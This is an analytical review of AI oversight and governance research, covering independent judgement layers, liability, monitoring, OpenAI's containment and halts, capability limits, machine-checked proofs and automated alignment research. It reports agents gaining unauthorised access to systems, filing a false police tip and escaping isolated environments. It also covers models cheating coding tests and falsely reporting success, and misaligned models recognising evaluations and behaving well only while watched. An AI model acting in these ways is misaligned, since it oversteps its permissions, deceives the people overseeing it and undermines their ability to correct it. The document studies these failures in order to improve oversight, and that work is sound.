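The ratings are only weak evidence that understanding matters less for some requirements than for others. Rost was the only rater, and one of the six cases, nuclear inspection, is only an analogy. In the other five, Rost rated three requirements as strained or failing for sentencing software, one for the FDA, three for the European Union's AI Act, four for the AI Security Institute and six for AI companies' voluntary commitments. Strain broadly rises with the capability of the systems, but the most capable systems also have the weakest rules.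 Rost acknowledges that six cases are too few to separate the effect of capability from that of weak rules.

The power to stop a system also depends on the system being unable or unwilling to resist. In the earlier paper, Rost considers why a system much more capable than its overseers would accept correction. It might value being correctable, but giving it that value is part of the alignment problem. Its design might make resistance impossible, but nobody has demonstrated such a design for a system that capable. Or it might lack the ability to resist, but that contradicts the assumption that it is much more capable than its overseers. Rost leaves open the possibility that a system could conclude for itself that it should accept correction. Overseers may therefore still be able to stop a system they no longer understand, but they need some reason to believe that the stop will work.

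### Separating the judge from the system

In *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, Sawaf (2026) thinks the main defect of current arrangements is that AI companies judge themselves. In Sawaf's view, a football team that officiates its own match isn't refereeing at all, and governance likewise requires a judge whose authority doesn't come from the party being judged. Sawaf applies this to companies that set and test their own safety thresholds, and to models that evaluate their own outputs. If a model drifts from its principles, its judgement of its own behaviour may drift too.

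Other fields separated these roles after costly failures. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made auditors of American companies more independent, and banks do not decide for themselves whether they hold enough capital. Sawaf argues that even a flawless internal check would not be enough, because outsiders could not verify that it was flawless.

Sawaf proposes a cross-spectrum test for comparing governance arrangements. The spectrum runs from harm to a single user, through deliberate misuse, to an AI system that takes serious action nobody authorised. An arrangement passes only if it is adequate at every point. Sawaf concludes that every current arrangement fails because each depends on the developer's cooperation. Even the European Union's AI Act relies mostly on what providers report about their models.

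Sawaf's remedy is a judgement layer between an AI system and its users. Every user input and every response or action by the system would pass through the layer before taking effect. The AI company would not be allowed to build, host or maintain it. The layer would answer to another body, apply rules that governments write, and work as fast as the system it governs. Outside authorities could inspect its decisions.

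This would make the judge independent of the company without cutting off its access to what the system does, but the judge might still not understand enough. No human can review every output at machine speed, so the layer would have to be software. Simple software could block bank transfers above a certain amount, but recognising a subtly harmful answer would probably require an AI judge, which someone would have to evaluate. Sawaf leaves the technical design to a later paper and offers no experiment, so it is too early to say that the proposal passes the cross-spectrum test.

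The claim that self-governance is incoherent also depends heavily on a strict definition of governance. An internal check gives outsiders no independent assurance, but it can still prevent harm. In other fields, regulators are less separate from the companies they judge than Sawaf's examples suggest. The FDA decides whether to approve a drug, but the manufacturer usually runs or pays for the trials, so even an independent judge may get much of its evidence from the company.

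### Liability and the record of what happened

A legal system can also leave companies to judge outputs and make them pay for their mistakes. Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI*, describes an economic model by Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu in which AI makes work cheap to produce while checking it stays expensive. Catalini expects successful companies to sell "liability as a service", taking responsibility for what their AI systems produce. Only those that understand the risks well enough to underwrite them will profit.

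An underwriter can price the risk of an AI system's mistakes without knowing whether any particular output is correct. Suppose a system drafts 10,000 contracts, and 20 of them contain mistakes that cost clients an average of $50,000 each. The total loss is $1 million, or $100 per contract, and a company can add that to its price without knowing which contracts are faulty. This works only if the company has a record of past failures and future contracts resemble past ones.

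Rare disasters leave no such record, and a company may be unable to pay for them. Suppose a decision creates a one-in-a-thousand chance of $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion. A company worth $500 billion can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is only $500 million, a twentieth of the expected damage. Compulsory insurance could narrow that gap, but the insurer would have to estimate the risk, which again requires an evaluation.

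Catalini and colleagues call using AI to check AI a "tempting shortcut", because two systems with the same assumptions can reinforce each other's errors. They also worry about the supply of human checkers, because people learn to verify work by doing junior jobs. They cite research that found employment among younger workers in AI-exposed occupations had fallen by about 16 percent.

The law would also have to change. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) proposes three reforms to hold companies responsible for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) also finds important gaps in liability for AI agents, especially for the developers of the underlying models.

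Liability depends on being able to find out what happened. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argues that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability, and that developers should not make systems more capable in ways that make them harder to scrutinise. The paper begins with a series of incidents that came to light in 2026. In one, OpenAI's internal agents spent several days gaining unauthorised access to systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In another, Anthropic's agents submitted a false tip to a real police department.

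A court considering the false tip might want to know whether a user had asked for it, whether someone else's text had misled the model, or whether the model had a tendency that its developer should have caught. The answer could determine who pays. Strict liability, which makes a party pay for harm regardless of fault, would avoid some of these questions, but the court would still have to trace the act to a particular system. Deciding how to prevent another false tip would require knowing what caused this one.

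The model's written reasoning may be the best record of why it acted. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Delaney, Guest and Araujo) explains that a monitor can also read a worrying intention in the reasoning and intervene before the model acts on it. But *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues) warns that changes in training methods, data or scale could make this reasoning less informative, and proposes tests that measure how much a monitor can learn from it. A law that requires systems to be monitorable would therefore need someone to run such tests and decide what result is good enough.

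### OpenAI's containment, halts and reviews

OpenAI's current practice combines several of these tools. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the company published on 18 November 2026, describes safeguards for research, internal use and public release. OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026), a Japanese news site, reported that a job also stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

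People who want to govern AI by limits have in mind conditions such as whether a model has internet access, which a program can check without anyone having to judge the model's intentions. However, the Hugging Face incident showed that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI now also monitors every internal use in which a model has access to tools.

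Monitoring requires more judgement than a network check. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes automated investigators that follow a model's reasoning and tool use, and classifiers that read its internal activity. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI halts the process, so staff do not have to prove that a process is dangerous to stop it.

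The rule helps only when a monitor raises an alert, and false alarms take up staff time. If monitors watched 10,000 jobs a day and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the harmless ones, staff would have to clear about 100 false alerts daily, which could take up to 50 hours at up to half an hour each. The company could reduce the number by making the monitors less sensitive, but they would then miss more real problems. To choose the right sensitivity, the company needs to estimate how often the monitors are wrong.

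OpenAI also reviews a model before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. Each review requires someone to decide whether the evidence is good enough. OpenAI makes that decision itself, although it has begun to let outside groups assess its alignment work and monitoring. The same need for evidence arises after a halt. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that OpenAI resumed some reinforcement learning after two weeks but kept its largest planned run on hold until it had "more evidence of alignment". OpenAI could impose the pause without deciding whether its models were aligned, but it had to judge their alignment to end the pause on those terms.

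### Limits on capability

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on how far their systems may exceed human abilities. The limit would rise in stages as confidence in safety grew. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) explains that developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each stage before going further. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, alongside other tests, to tell when a model has reached a threshold.

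Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4 to the four words that came next in a passage. The product of these is 1/256, and its fourth root is 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse of that root, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. For n words with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n), and a lower number means better prediction.

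Perplexity is attractive for governance because the passage contains the correct answers. An examiner who understands no physics can calculate the perplexity of a model that writes incomprehensible physics. A fair comparison requires testing every model on the same text, which none of them may have seen in training. For now, the measurements come from the companies that the limit would restrict. OpenAI, for example, has published how its own perplexity scores have changed over time.

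Perplexity can also miss gains in ability. Reinforcement learning can improve a model's performance on tasks without improving its predictions of text, so a model might become much more capable while its perplexity stayed the same. A limit based on perplexity alone could push companies towards more reinforcement learning. This problem weakens the case for perplexity as the main measure, but it matters less if perplexity is one of several.

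Even a perfect measure of capability would indicate only when a safety check was due. OpenAI wants the first check to test how well people can monitor a model, but its proposal doesn't set the threshold for triggering the check or the standard for passing it. Nobody can calculate whether monitoring is adequate the way an examiner can calculate perplexity.

### Slowing down without waiting for a warning

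A company can also slow down without finding that a particular model is dangerous. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies should improve capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced that Anthropic, which Amodei leads, had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The company wanted better alignment and better security for its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

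Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Anyone with access to the company's records could check these waiting periods by comparing dates. But a fixed delay does not establish that a model is safe. Amodei says that Anthropic now requires a higher standard of alignment and security, and Anthropic decides whether it has met that standard. Outside specialists could test the security by trying to break in, with the company's permission, but testing the alignment is much harder.

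Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, considers the announcement a step in the right direction but far too small. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimated that the six-week delay to one training run would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, since Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research in the meantime. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an international agreement. Other countries would then have to verify that companies were keeping to it.

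Amodei also proposes a legal speed limit to stop AI systems from fully taking over the work of improving AI. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses this as one of five principles. Enforcing the limit would require measuring how much AI contributes to progress in AI research. Someone would have to separate the effect of better models from the effect of more computers and staff, probably using the companies' internal records.

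### What can trigger a limit

All of these measures depend on someone recognising when a limit applies or when there is a reason to halt. If that requires an evaluation nobody can carry out, governing by limits has not avoided the original problem. Defenders of limits can rightly point out that computing power, access and effects are easier to measure than intentions, but none of the three is a complete substitute for evaluating the system.

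Computing power comes closest to what nuclear inspectors measure. Training a frontier model takes many chips and a lot of electricity, and an inspector could count the chips and check how long they ran without knowing what the model had learned. But as methods improve, the same amount of computation produces a more capable model. Suppose the computation needed for a given ability halves every year, and a law permits training runs of up to 10²⁶ operations. After five years, a permitted run could produce a model that would originally have taken 32 times as much computation, or 3.2 × 10²⁷ operations. The regulator would have to keep lowering the limit, and to know by how much, it would have to measure what the models could do.

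Limits on access are also fairly easy to check, since an engineer can list the networks, accounts and machines a system is allowed to reach. It is harder to know whether the barriers will hold. A software barrier that contains one model may not contain a more capable one, and, as Barnett and Thiergart argued, tests can show what a model can do but not what it cannot do. A computer with no network connection is safer in this respect but less useful, and people still read its output and may act on it.

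Effects are easiest to judge when they are visible and limited. A user knows when an AI agent has deleted the wrong files, even if the agent's reasons are obscure. Regulators can learn from many small failures like this and tighten the rules. But they cannot safely wait for the first catastrophe, and some harms are hard to trace to their cause. Catalini cites the 2010 "flash crash" in financial markets, in which complex automated systems failed in ways that people did not fully understand at the time.

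Stopping a system is easier to justify than letting it continue. A single confirmed break-in is enough reason to halt a model, and recognising one may take no special insight into the model's reasoning. To restart the model, someone must conclude that there won't be another break-in, and a month without incidents is only weak evidence of that. A regulator can require the system to stay off until the company makes an adequate case for restarting it. But if nobody knows how to make such a case, the rule becomes a ban, and competition will push companies to resume on weaker evidence.

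Developers also cannot use these limits to check whether an AI system's answers are correct. If a system proposes a new battery design, engineers can build the battery in a secure laboratory and measure how it performs, even if they cannot follow the theory behind it. Some work cannot be tested this way. Leike's plan, for example, relies on an AI system to help work out how to supervise superintelligence. Its developers could restrict what the system can access and shut it down at any time, but they would still have to judge whether its solution was sound before using it on a more capable system.

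## Is checking an answer easier than producing it?

The four positions on governing very capable AI systems disagree first about how hard it is to check work that the checker could not have done. Leike's principle that evaluation is easier than generation is clearly true of a maze, where finding the way out may take an hour but following a marked route takes a minute. It is less clearly true of a plan to reform a school system, because someone who could not have written a good plan may not recognise one.

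Much depends on what produces the verdict.

| What produces the verdict | Example | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| A program checks a proof | A theorem | Whether the formal statement means what they intended |
| Someone runs the result | Software, or a new battery | Whether the tests resemble real use |
| Time passes | A forecast of next year's inflation | Whether they can afford to wait, and whether a success was luck |
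| People weigh the evidence | A claim that an AI model is safe | Nearly everything |

Many pieces of work need several of these checks. A chemist can test a new drug in a dish within days, but a trial takes some years to show whether patients recover, and doctors then have to weigh the benefits against the side effects. People who expect oversight to keep up with AI tend to think of the checks at the top of the table, while sceptics tend to think of those at the bottom.

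### Proofs that nobody needs to read

Mathematics is the best example of answers being easier to check than to produce. In November 2026, AI systems settled several problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for years, and a proof-checking program called Lean confirmed the results.

One was the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, about walking along the edges of many-sided shapes. A cube has six faces in three dimensions, and a walker can get from any corner to any other along at most 6 − 3 = 3 edges. Hirsch asked whether n − d edges are always enough for a shape with n faces in d dimensions. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but it needed only about 5 percent more edges, so mathematicians asked instead whether the number of edges needed is always at most some polynomial in n and d. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls leading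 a public collaboration that tried to settle this question in 2010. OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial conjecture on 24 November.

In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts accepted the disproof of the conjecture without looking at it, because it came with a Lean certificate. The counterexample itself was too large to inspect. According to an AI system that Huiberts consulted, the smallest shape in the construction has 10^(10^19) dimensions.

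The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which had been open since 2008, implies that a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) describes how a research system at the startup Physical Superintelligence, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found a proof on the third day of a run. The proof passed verification in Lean, a proof-checking program, and four researchers who had recently settled a special case then read it.

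Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, had not yet understood the proof when it came out. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), he says he believes it anyway because it has a Lean certificate and experts have read it. An earlier failed proof shows why the certificate matters. In *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, Aaronson had welcomed a 19-page proof by two mathematicians that looked "very approachable and clear" but turned out to be wrong.

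Some of the new proofs are far too long for anyone to read. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Anthropic models working with Levent Alpöge proved a generalised form of the hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Even at one line every two seconds, which is too fast to understand much, reading it for eight hours a day would take more than three years.

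### Why people trust a small checker

A formal proof spells out every step of an argument, down to the basic rules of logic. Until recently people had to write such proofs by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres, for example, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its models had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines over 11 days.

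Only a small part of Lean's large codebase, called the kernel, has to be right. The rest helps an author write the proof and translates it into elementary steps. The kernel then checks each step against fixed rules and rejects the proof if any step breaks one. What the kernel accepts doesn't depend on whether the author is careless, malicious, or much cleverer than anyone who will read the proof. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the kernel only has to check a given proof rather than find one.

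A kernel is therefore close to an outside evaluator in every sense. It can check the proof without the author's help, it has no stake in the result, and an author can influence it only by exploiting a fault in its code.

*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes one such fault, which came to light in July. Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance, that Lean accepted. (The conjecture says that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd.) The kernel had failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition. Three days later another researcher reduced the trick to a short proof of a contradiction. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so an author could have used this trick to make Lean accept any statement.

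De Moura, who created Lean, and his colleagues pushed a fix within an hour of the report. The false disproof had also passed an older version of nanoda, a separately written kernel, because of an unrelated bug that nanoda's maintainers had already fixed. A third checker had the same fault as the official kernel because its developer had copied that part of the design. OpenAI then used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to search the official kernel for further mistakes. The system found several, and nanoda caught all of them.

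This record is mostly reassuring. The kernel is small enough for people to search thoroughly, and a fault that one team finds stays fixed for every later proof. To get a false theorem accepted, someone now needs a different undiscovered bug in each independent kernel. Yampolskiy's regress of checkers does not quite end, because we still have to trust the kernel, but the kernel is a short program that many people have examined, and it does not grow as proofs get longer.

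### Whether the theorem is the right one

The kernel establishes that a formal statement follows from the axioms. A person still has to check that it is the intended statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem as a warning. In this version, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3. The statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

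That mistake would be noticed, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately misworded Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The misworded version used arithmetic in which subtraction stops at zero, so 6 − 20 is 0, and a test that only checks for a difference of zero accepts 3 + 3 as a way of making 20. This version is true and easy to prove, and it passed all six kernel checks. Karazoupis then tried 999,998 even numbers, and the pair (3, 3) gave the wrong sum for every one except 6.

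A Lean expert would probably spot either mistake because the statements are short, but other statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. At the time of Xena's post, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, without a proof, needed more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Lean's standard library. For a recent proof of the classification of finite simple groups, about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what the theorem means, and Xena had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that these definitions are right is that the theorem could be proved, since a wrong definition would probably have made it false.

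Readers can also assume that a check covered more than it did. OpenAI published Lean code alongside 290 of its mathematical results in October. In about 38 cases, according to Xena, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said it did, but a hurried reader could easily think so. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) describes a related problem with the disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption that certain search problems take exponentially long. OpenAI's machine-checked theorem was weaker than the one it had announced. According to Anthropic's paper, AI models had compared its Lean proof with the printed one, so that step still relied on AI judgment.

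*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, does not correspond to the written proof. A faithful translation requires resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose, and the paper proves that this is in general harder than the halting problem. These results matter a good deal to anyone who wants to learn from the written argument, but less to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, because a valid formal proof of a correct formal statement is enough for that.

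Programmers can reduce the remaining human work. Lean has a tool called Comparator that takes a challenge file and a solution file, plus the names of the theorems and a list of permitted axioms. A person can write or read the first file and leave the kernel to check the millions of lines in the second.

We can be certain that a theorem is true even when its proof is hard to understand. In October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years and found the paper impossible to read without AI help. But the proof had a Lean certificate, which settles whether it is correct, and I think most people would count this as a win for the view that checking an answer is easier than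 producing it.

But it helps only where somebody can write down the property they care about, and nobody has formally stated what it means for an AI system to be aligned.

### Research with no answer to check against

Some of the most important work in AI safety has no equivalent of a kernel. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of the research needed to show that their successors are safe. Each generation helps produce an overall safety assessment of the next, which estimates the probability that the new system is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). If that probability is high enough, developers deploy the new system and it joins the research.

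Bowkis and colleagues argue that even if the agents doing the research are not scheming, the plan could still end with people confidently deploying a dangerous system, because the work includes tasks that have no clear criterion of success and on which human judgement errs systematically. A task without a clear criterion can still be easy to supervise if people judge it reliably. For example, people reliably recognise pictures of buses, even though it is hard to define exactly what makes something a picture of a bus. Deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a much more capable one is hard to supervise because it has both problems.

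Scientists have often recovered from bad judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, but they gave up the idea after new experiments and a better theory. Researchers on AI capabilities can correct their mistakes even faster, since they can train a model, measure its performance and try again. But deploying a powerful system and waiting is not a safe way to find out whether it is misaligned. Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, and they may be unable to undo the first serious mistake.

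Training makes the remaining mistakes harder to find. Suppose a model's research drafts contain 100 obvious mistakes and 100 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90 percent of the obvious mistakes and 10 percent of the subtle ones. If training removes each kind at the rate reviewers catch it, 10 obvious and 90 subtle mistakes remain. Reviewers now find 18 mistakes instead of 100, so the work looks more than five times as clean, but they still miss 82, down from 100.

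The research has improved in this example, and a developer would be right to prefer the trained model. The danger is in using the mistakes reviewers find to judge how many remain. Human researchers also want to please their reviewers, but Bowkis and colleagues expect training to push AI systems harder to do so. They also expect AI systems to make mistakes that no human would think to look for. For instance, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model being tested could see the name.

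Models already produce work that looks better than it is. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 percent of samples. Both are older models, and the figures support only part of the argument. Researchers could count these cases because the tasks had a clear criterion for success. Nobody knows how often similar things happen in open-ended research.

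### How sound pieces make an unsound whole

A safety assessment can also be wrong even when every study in it is competent. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with evidence that the next system is not scheming. Together they make a strong case if they are independent, but if they all rely on the same theory of how models behave, an error in that theory could make them all wrong.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a developer initially sees a 50 percent chance that the system is scheming, and that ten papers would lower this to 0.1 percent if they were independent. But the papers all rely on the same theory, and after reading them the developer still sees a 20 percent chance that the theory is wrong, in which case the papers are no evidence either way. The probability of scheming is then 0.8 × 0.1 percent plus 0.2 × 50 percent, or about 10 percent. That is about a hundred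 times the figure from treating the papers as independent, even though nobody lied or made a mistake in any single paper.

The developer in this example at least knows about the shared theory. Papers may also share an assumption that no one has noticed, or depend on the same habits of mind in the agents that wrote them and the people who reviewed them. The links between papers can also change. For example, if a new system learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would stop being good evidence at the same time. Asking an agent to pick out the few papers that matter most would make the evidence easier to add up, but the developer would have to trust the agent's choice.

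Splitting the problem into smaller questions, as in debate, does not obviously help. Some of these are still matters of judgement, and someone has to combine the answers while allowing for the connections between them. Bowkis and colleagues think existing scalable oversight methods have no good way to do this.

Their argument is about what could go wrong, and they don't estimate how likely it is. Safety engineers in other fields also combine related evidence, and some diagram which claims depend on which. A cautious developer could leave a wide margin for assumptions nobody has spotted. But a margin that accurately reflected this uncertainty might be too wide to justify deploying anything, which is roughly Westover's complaint about safety cases.

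### How much alignment research is like this

In the 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith sorts alignment research by the tools available for evaluating it. In some of it, researchers try to improve a score. Some resembles ordinary experimental science, where people have to interpret the results but can run further experiments when they disagree. The rest is conceptual research, where experiments and formal methods help little, so judging it is more like judging philosophy or predictions about the distant future.

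The categories depend on how work can be checked, not on how much insight it takes. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith would not count it as conceptual research, because other people could test its predictions and check its mathematics.

Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about the experimental part. People have a decent record of evaluating work in biology and physics, and companies that want AI to do science will have to solve many of the same problems. Carlsmith is also cautiously optimistic that developers can build an AI system that does alignment research as well as the best humans without first making major conceptual advances that experiments can't test. If so, people could postpone the hardest judgements until they had that system's help.

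Experiments still require judgement. One laboratory might find that a chemical signal between nerve cells disappears in one millisecond, and another that it takes ten. Both results could be repeatable if one team timed how long the chemical took to leave the gap between the cells and the other timed how long the cells took to reabsorb it. Repeating the experiments would not reveal that the teams had measured different things. Somebody has to ask what each experiment is measuring, and that question comes up constantly in alignment research.

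Carlsmith therefore disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues less than it first appears. Both accept that some of the work is hard to evaluate. The open question is whether a developer can get a trustworthy assistant without relying on that hard-to-evaluate work. A safety assessment seems to rely on it from the beginning, since someone has to decide what the experiments imply about the next model.

### Automated researchers and an objective score

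In August 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an attempt by Chen, Wen and Kirchner to automate a part of alignment research that does have a score. They had AI agents try to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. The ten included deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

Five agents, each running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one behaviour at a time for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper on it before seeing any results. After a monitoring model checked the code, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks. The agents shared their results and tried again. They were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or train on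 the benchmarks.

Each benchmark score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. For example, a method that raised a model from 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale that ends at 1 scored one half. Chen and colleagues combined these scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them before taking a root, so a method that achieved no improvement on one benchmark scored zero overall. They also kept one benchmark hidden from the agents and rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

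For all ten behaviours, the agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety research, covering seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues point out that the comparison favours the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

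A smaller experiment is closer to what a developer would need. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The resulting model scored 65 percent on an automated audit, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full alignment training. At least by this measure, the weaker model achieved much of what the full training did.

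Chen and colleagues cite the warning from Bowkis and colleagues and argue that it does not apply here, because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". This is a good but partial answer. The agents proposed 1,601 methods, far more than people could have judged one by one, and a flattering write-up could not raise a score. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 methods, mostly by agents that reran the same method hoping for a lucky result, and included none of the 39 among their reported methods.

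### Whether the benchmark measures what matters

Chen and colleagues still had to decide whether each benchmark measures what it is supposed to, such as deception. They did this by hand, reading about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each benchmark before including it. That is much less work than judging 1,601 methods, but it requires the kind of judgement that Bowkis and colleagues worry about, and every later result depends on it.

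The experiments show that a high score does not guarantee the behaviour it is meant to measure. When the agents worked on a single benchmark, their improvements did not generalise, so Chen and colleagues used several. In another run, they asked the agents for more novel methods. The new method for reducing deference to users scored at least as well on the benchmarks as the earlier ones, but did worse in the audit. The benchmarks alone would not have revealed this problem, and there is no definitive measurement to check the audit against.

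Not all the scores are objective, either, because some benchmarks use a language model as the grader instead of matching answers against fixed rules. In the main experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 both conducted the audits and judged them. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that their check on general abilities could exclude only a collapse. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten behaviours, by between 9.5 and 12 points for half of them, but the methods still passed because the test was too small to rule out chance.

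They say that their results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise, and that an agent has nothing to work towards when a failure is too new to have a benchmark. So the study supports Carlsmith's optimism about work that can be scored, but does little to answer Bowkis and colleagues, who worry about inferring a system's safety from such scores.

The same division appears in AI progress more generally. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. One likely reason is that developers can reward a model for correct proofs millions of times without relying on human judgement. If the gap lasts, AI systems will keep producing results that are easy to confirm but give less help with the judgements people find hardest. The gap may also be larger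 or smaller than it appears, because performance on open-ended work is much harder to measure.

### Tests with known answers

Researchers could test how well people check open-ended work by using questions whose answers they already know. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two sources of such questions. One is tasks that are hard for a newcomer but easy for a specialist, whose verdict serves as the answer. The other is completed projects whose results came out after a model's training data ends, so that the model cannot remember them.

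One of their proposals is a contest in which one team prompts an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team looks for them with AI assistance. The collection should also include papers without planted errors, so that reviewers can't succeed just by objecting to everything. If newcomers with AI help did nearly as well as specialists, and kept doing so as the agent hiding the errors became more capable, that would be strong evidence for Leike's principle outside mathematics. If they fell behind, it would be a bad sign for the whole chain of oversight.

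To test whether reviewers notice mistakes they aren't expecting, it would be better to use real mistakes from finished projects that only later work exposed than to plant them. Real mistakes like these are rarer, and someone has to establish what went wrong in each.

An assessment can be wrong even when each paper behind it is sound, so catching errors in single papers would not be enough. Bowkis and colleagues also propose testing how well AI agents predict connected events. Researchers could extend this by giving people and AI systems a set of related studies on a question that has since been settled, and asking how likely each answer is. Over many such questions, conclusions held with 99 percent confidence should be right about 99 times in 100. If they were right only 90 times, the evaluators would have counted the same evidence more than once, or made some other mistake with the same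 effect.

None of these experiments needs a superhuman system, and a research group could begin most of them now. But they rely on questions that somebody has already answered. A good result would show that AI help lets people check some answers they couldn't check alone, and developers would still have to judge how well it works on harder questions that nobody has answered.

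## Do tests stay valid when the system can recognise them?

Being able to judge a model's work is of limited use if the model behaves differently while being judged. Sceptics of AI oversight expect capable models to recognise tests and behave well only during them. People who think oversight can keep up expect evaluators to notice such behaviour and correct for it.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that developers test 1,000 models, of which 100 are misaligned. If 99 percent of the aligned models and 20 percent of the misaligned ones pass, then 891 aligned and 20 misaligned models pass. A pass therefore lowers the probability that a model is misaligned from 10 percent to about 2.2 percent (20 of 911).

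If the misaligned models recognise the test and also pass 99 percent of the time, 990 models pass and 99 of them are misaligned. The probability that a passing model is misaligned is therefore still 10 percent. The results look better than before because more models passed, but a pass is no longer evidence that a model is aligned. If only half of the misaligned models recognise the test, a pass lowers the probability of misalignment to about 6.3 percent.

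A test loses value only to the extent that misaligned models both recognise it and change their behaviour. A sound model that recognises the test would have passed anyway, and a misaligned model that recognises it but carries on as usual still fails four times in five. When misaligned models do change their behaviour, passing shows only that a model can behave well, much as a test in Mahran's theory puts a lower bound on a model's ability but no upper bound.

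### How often models suspect a test

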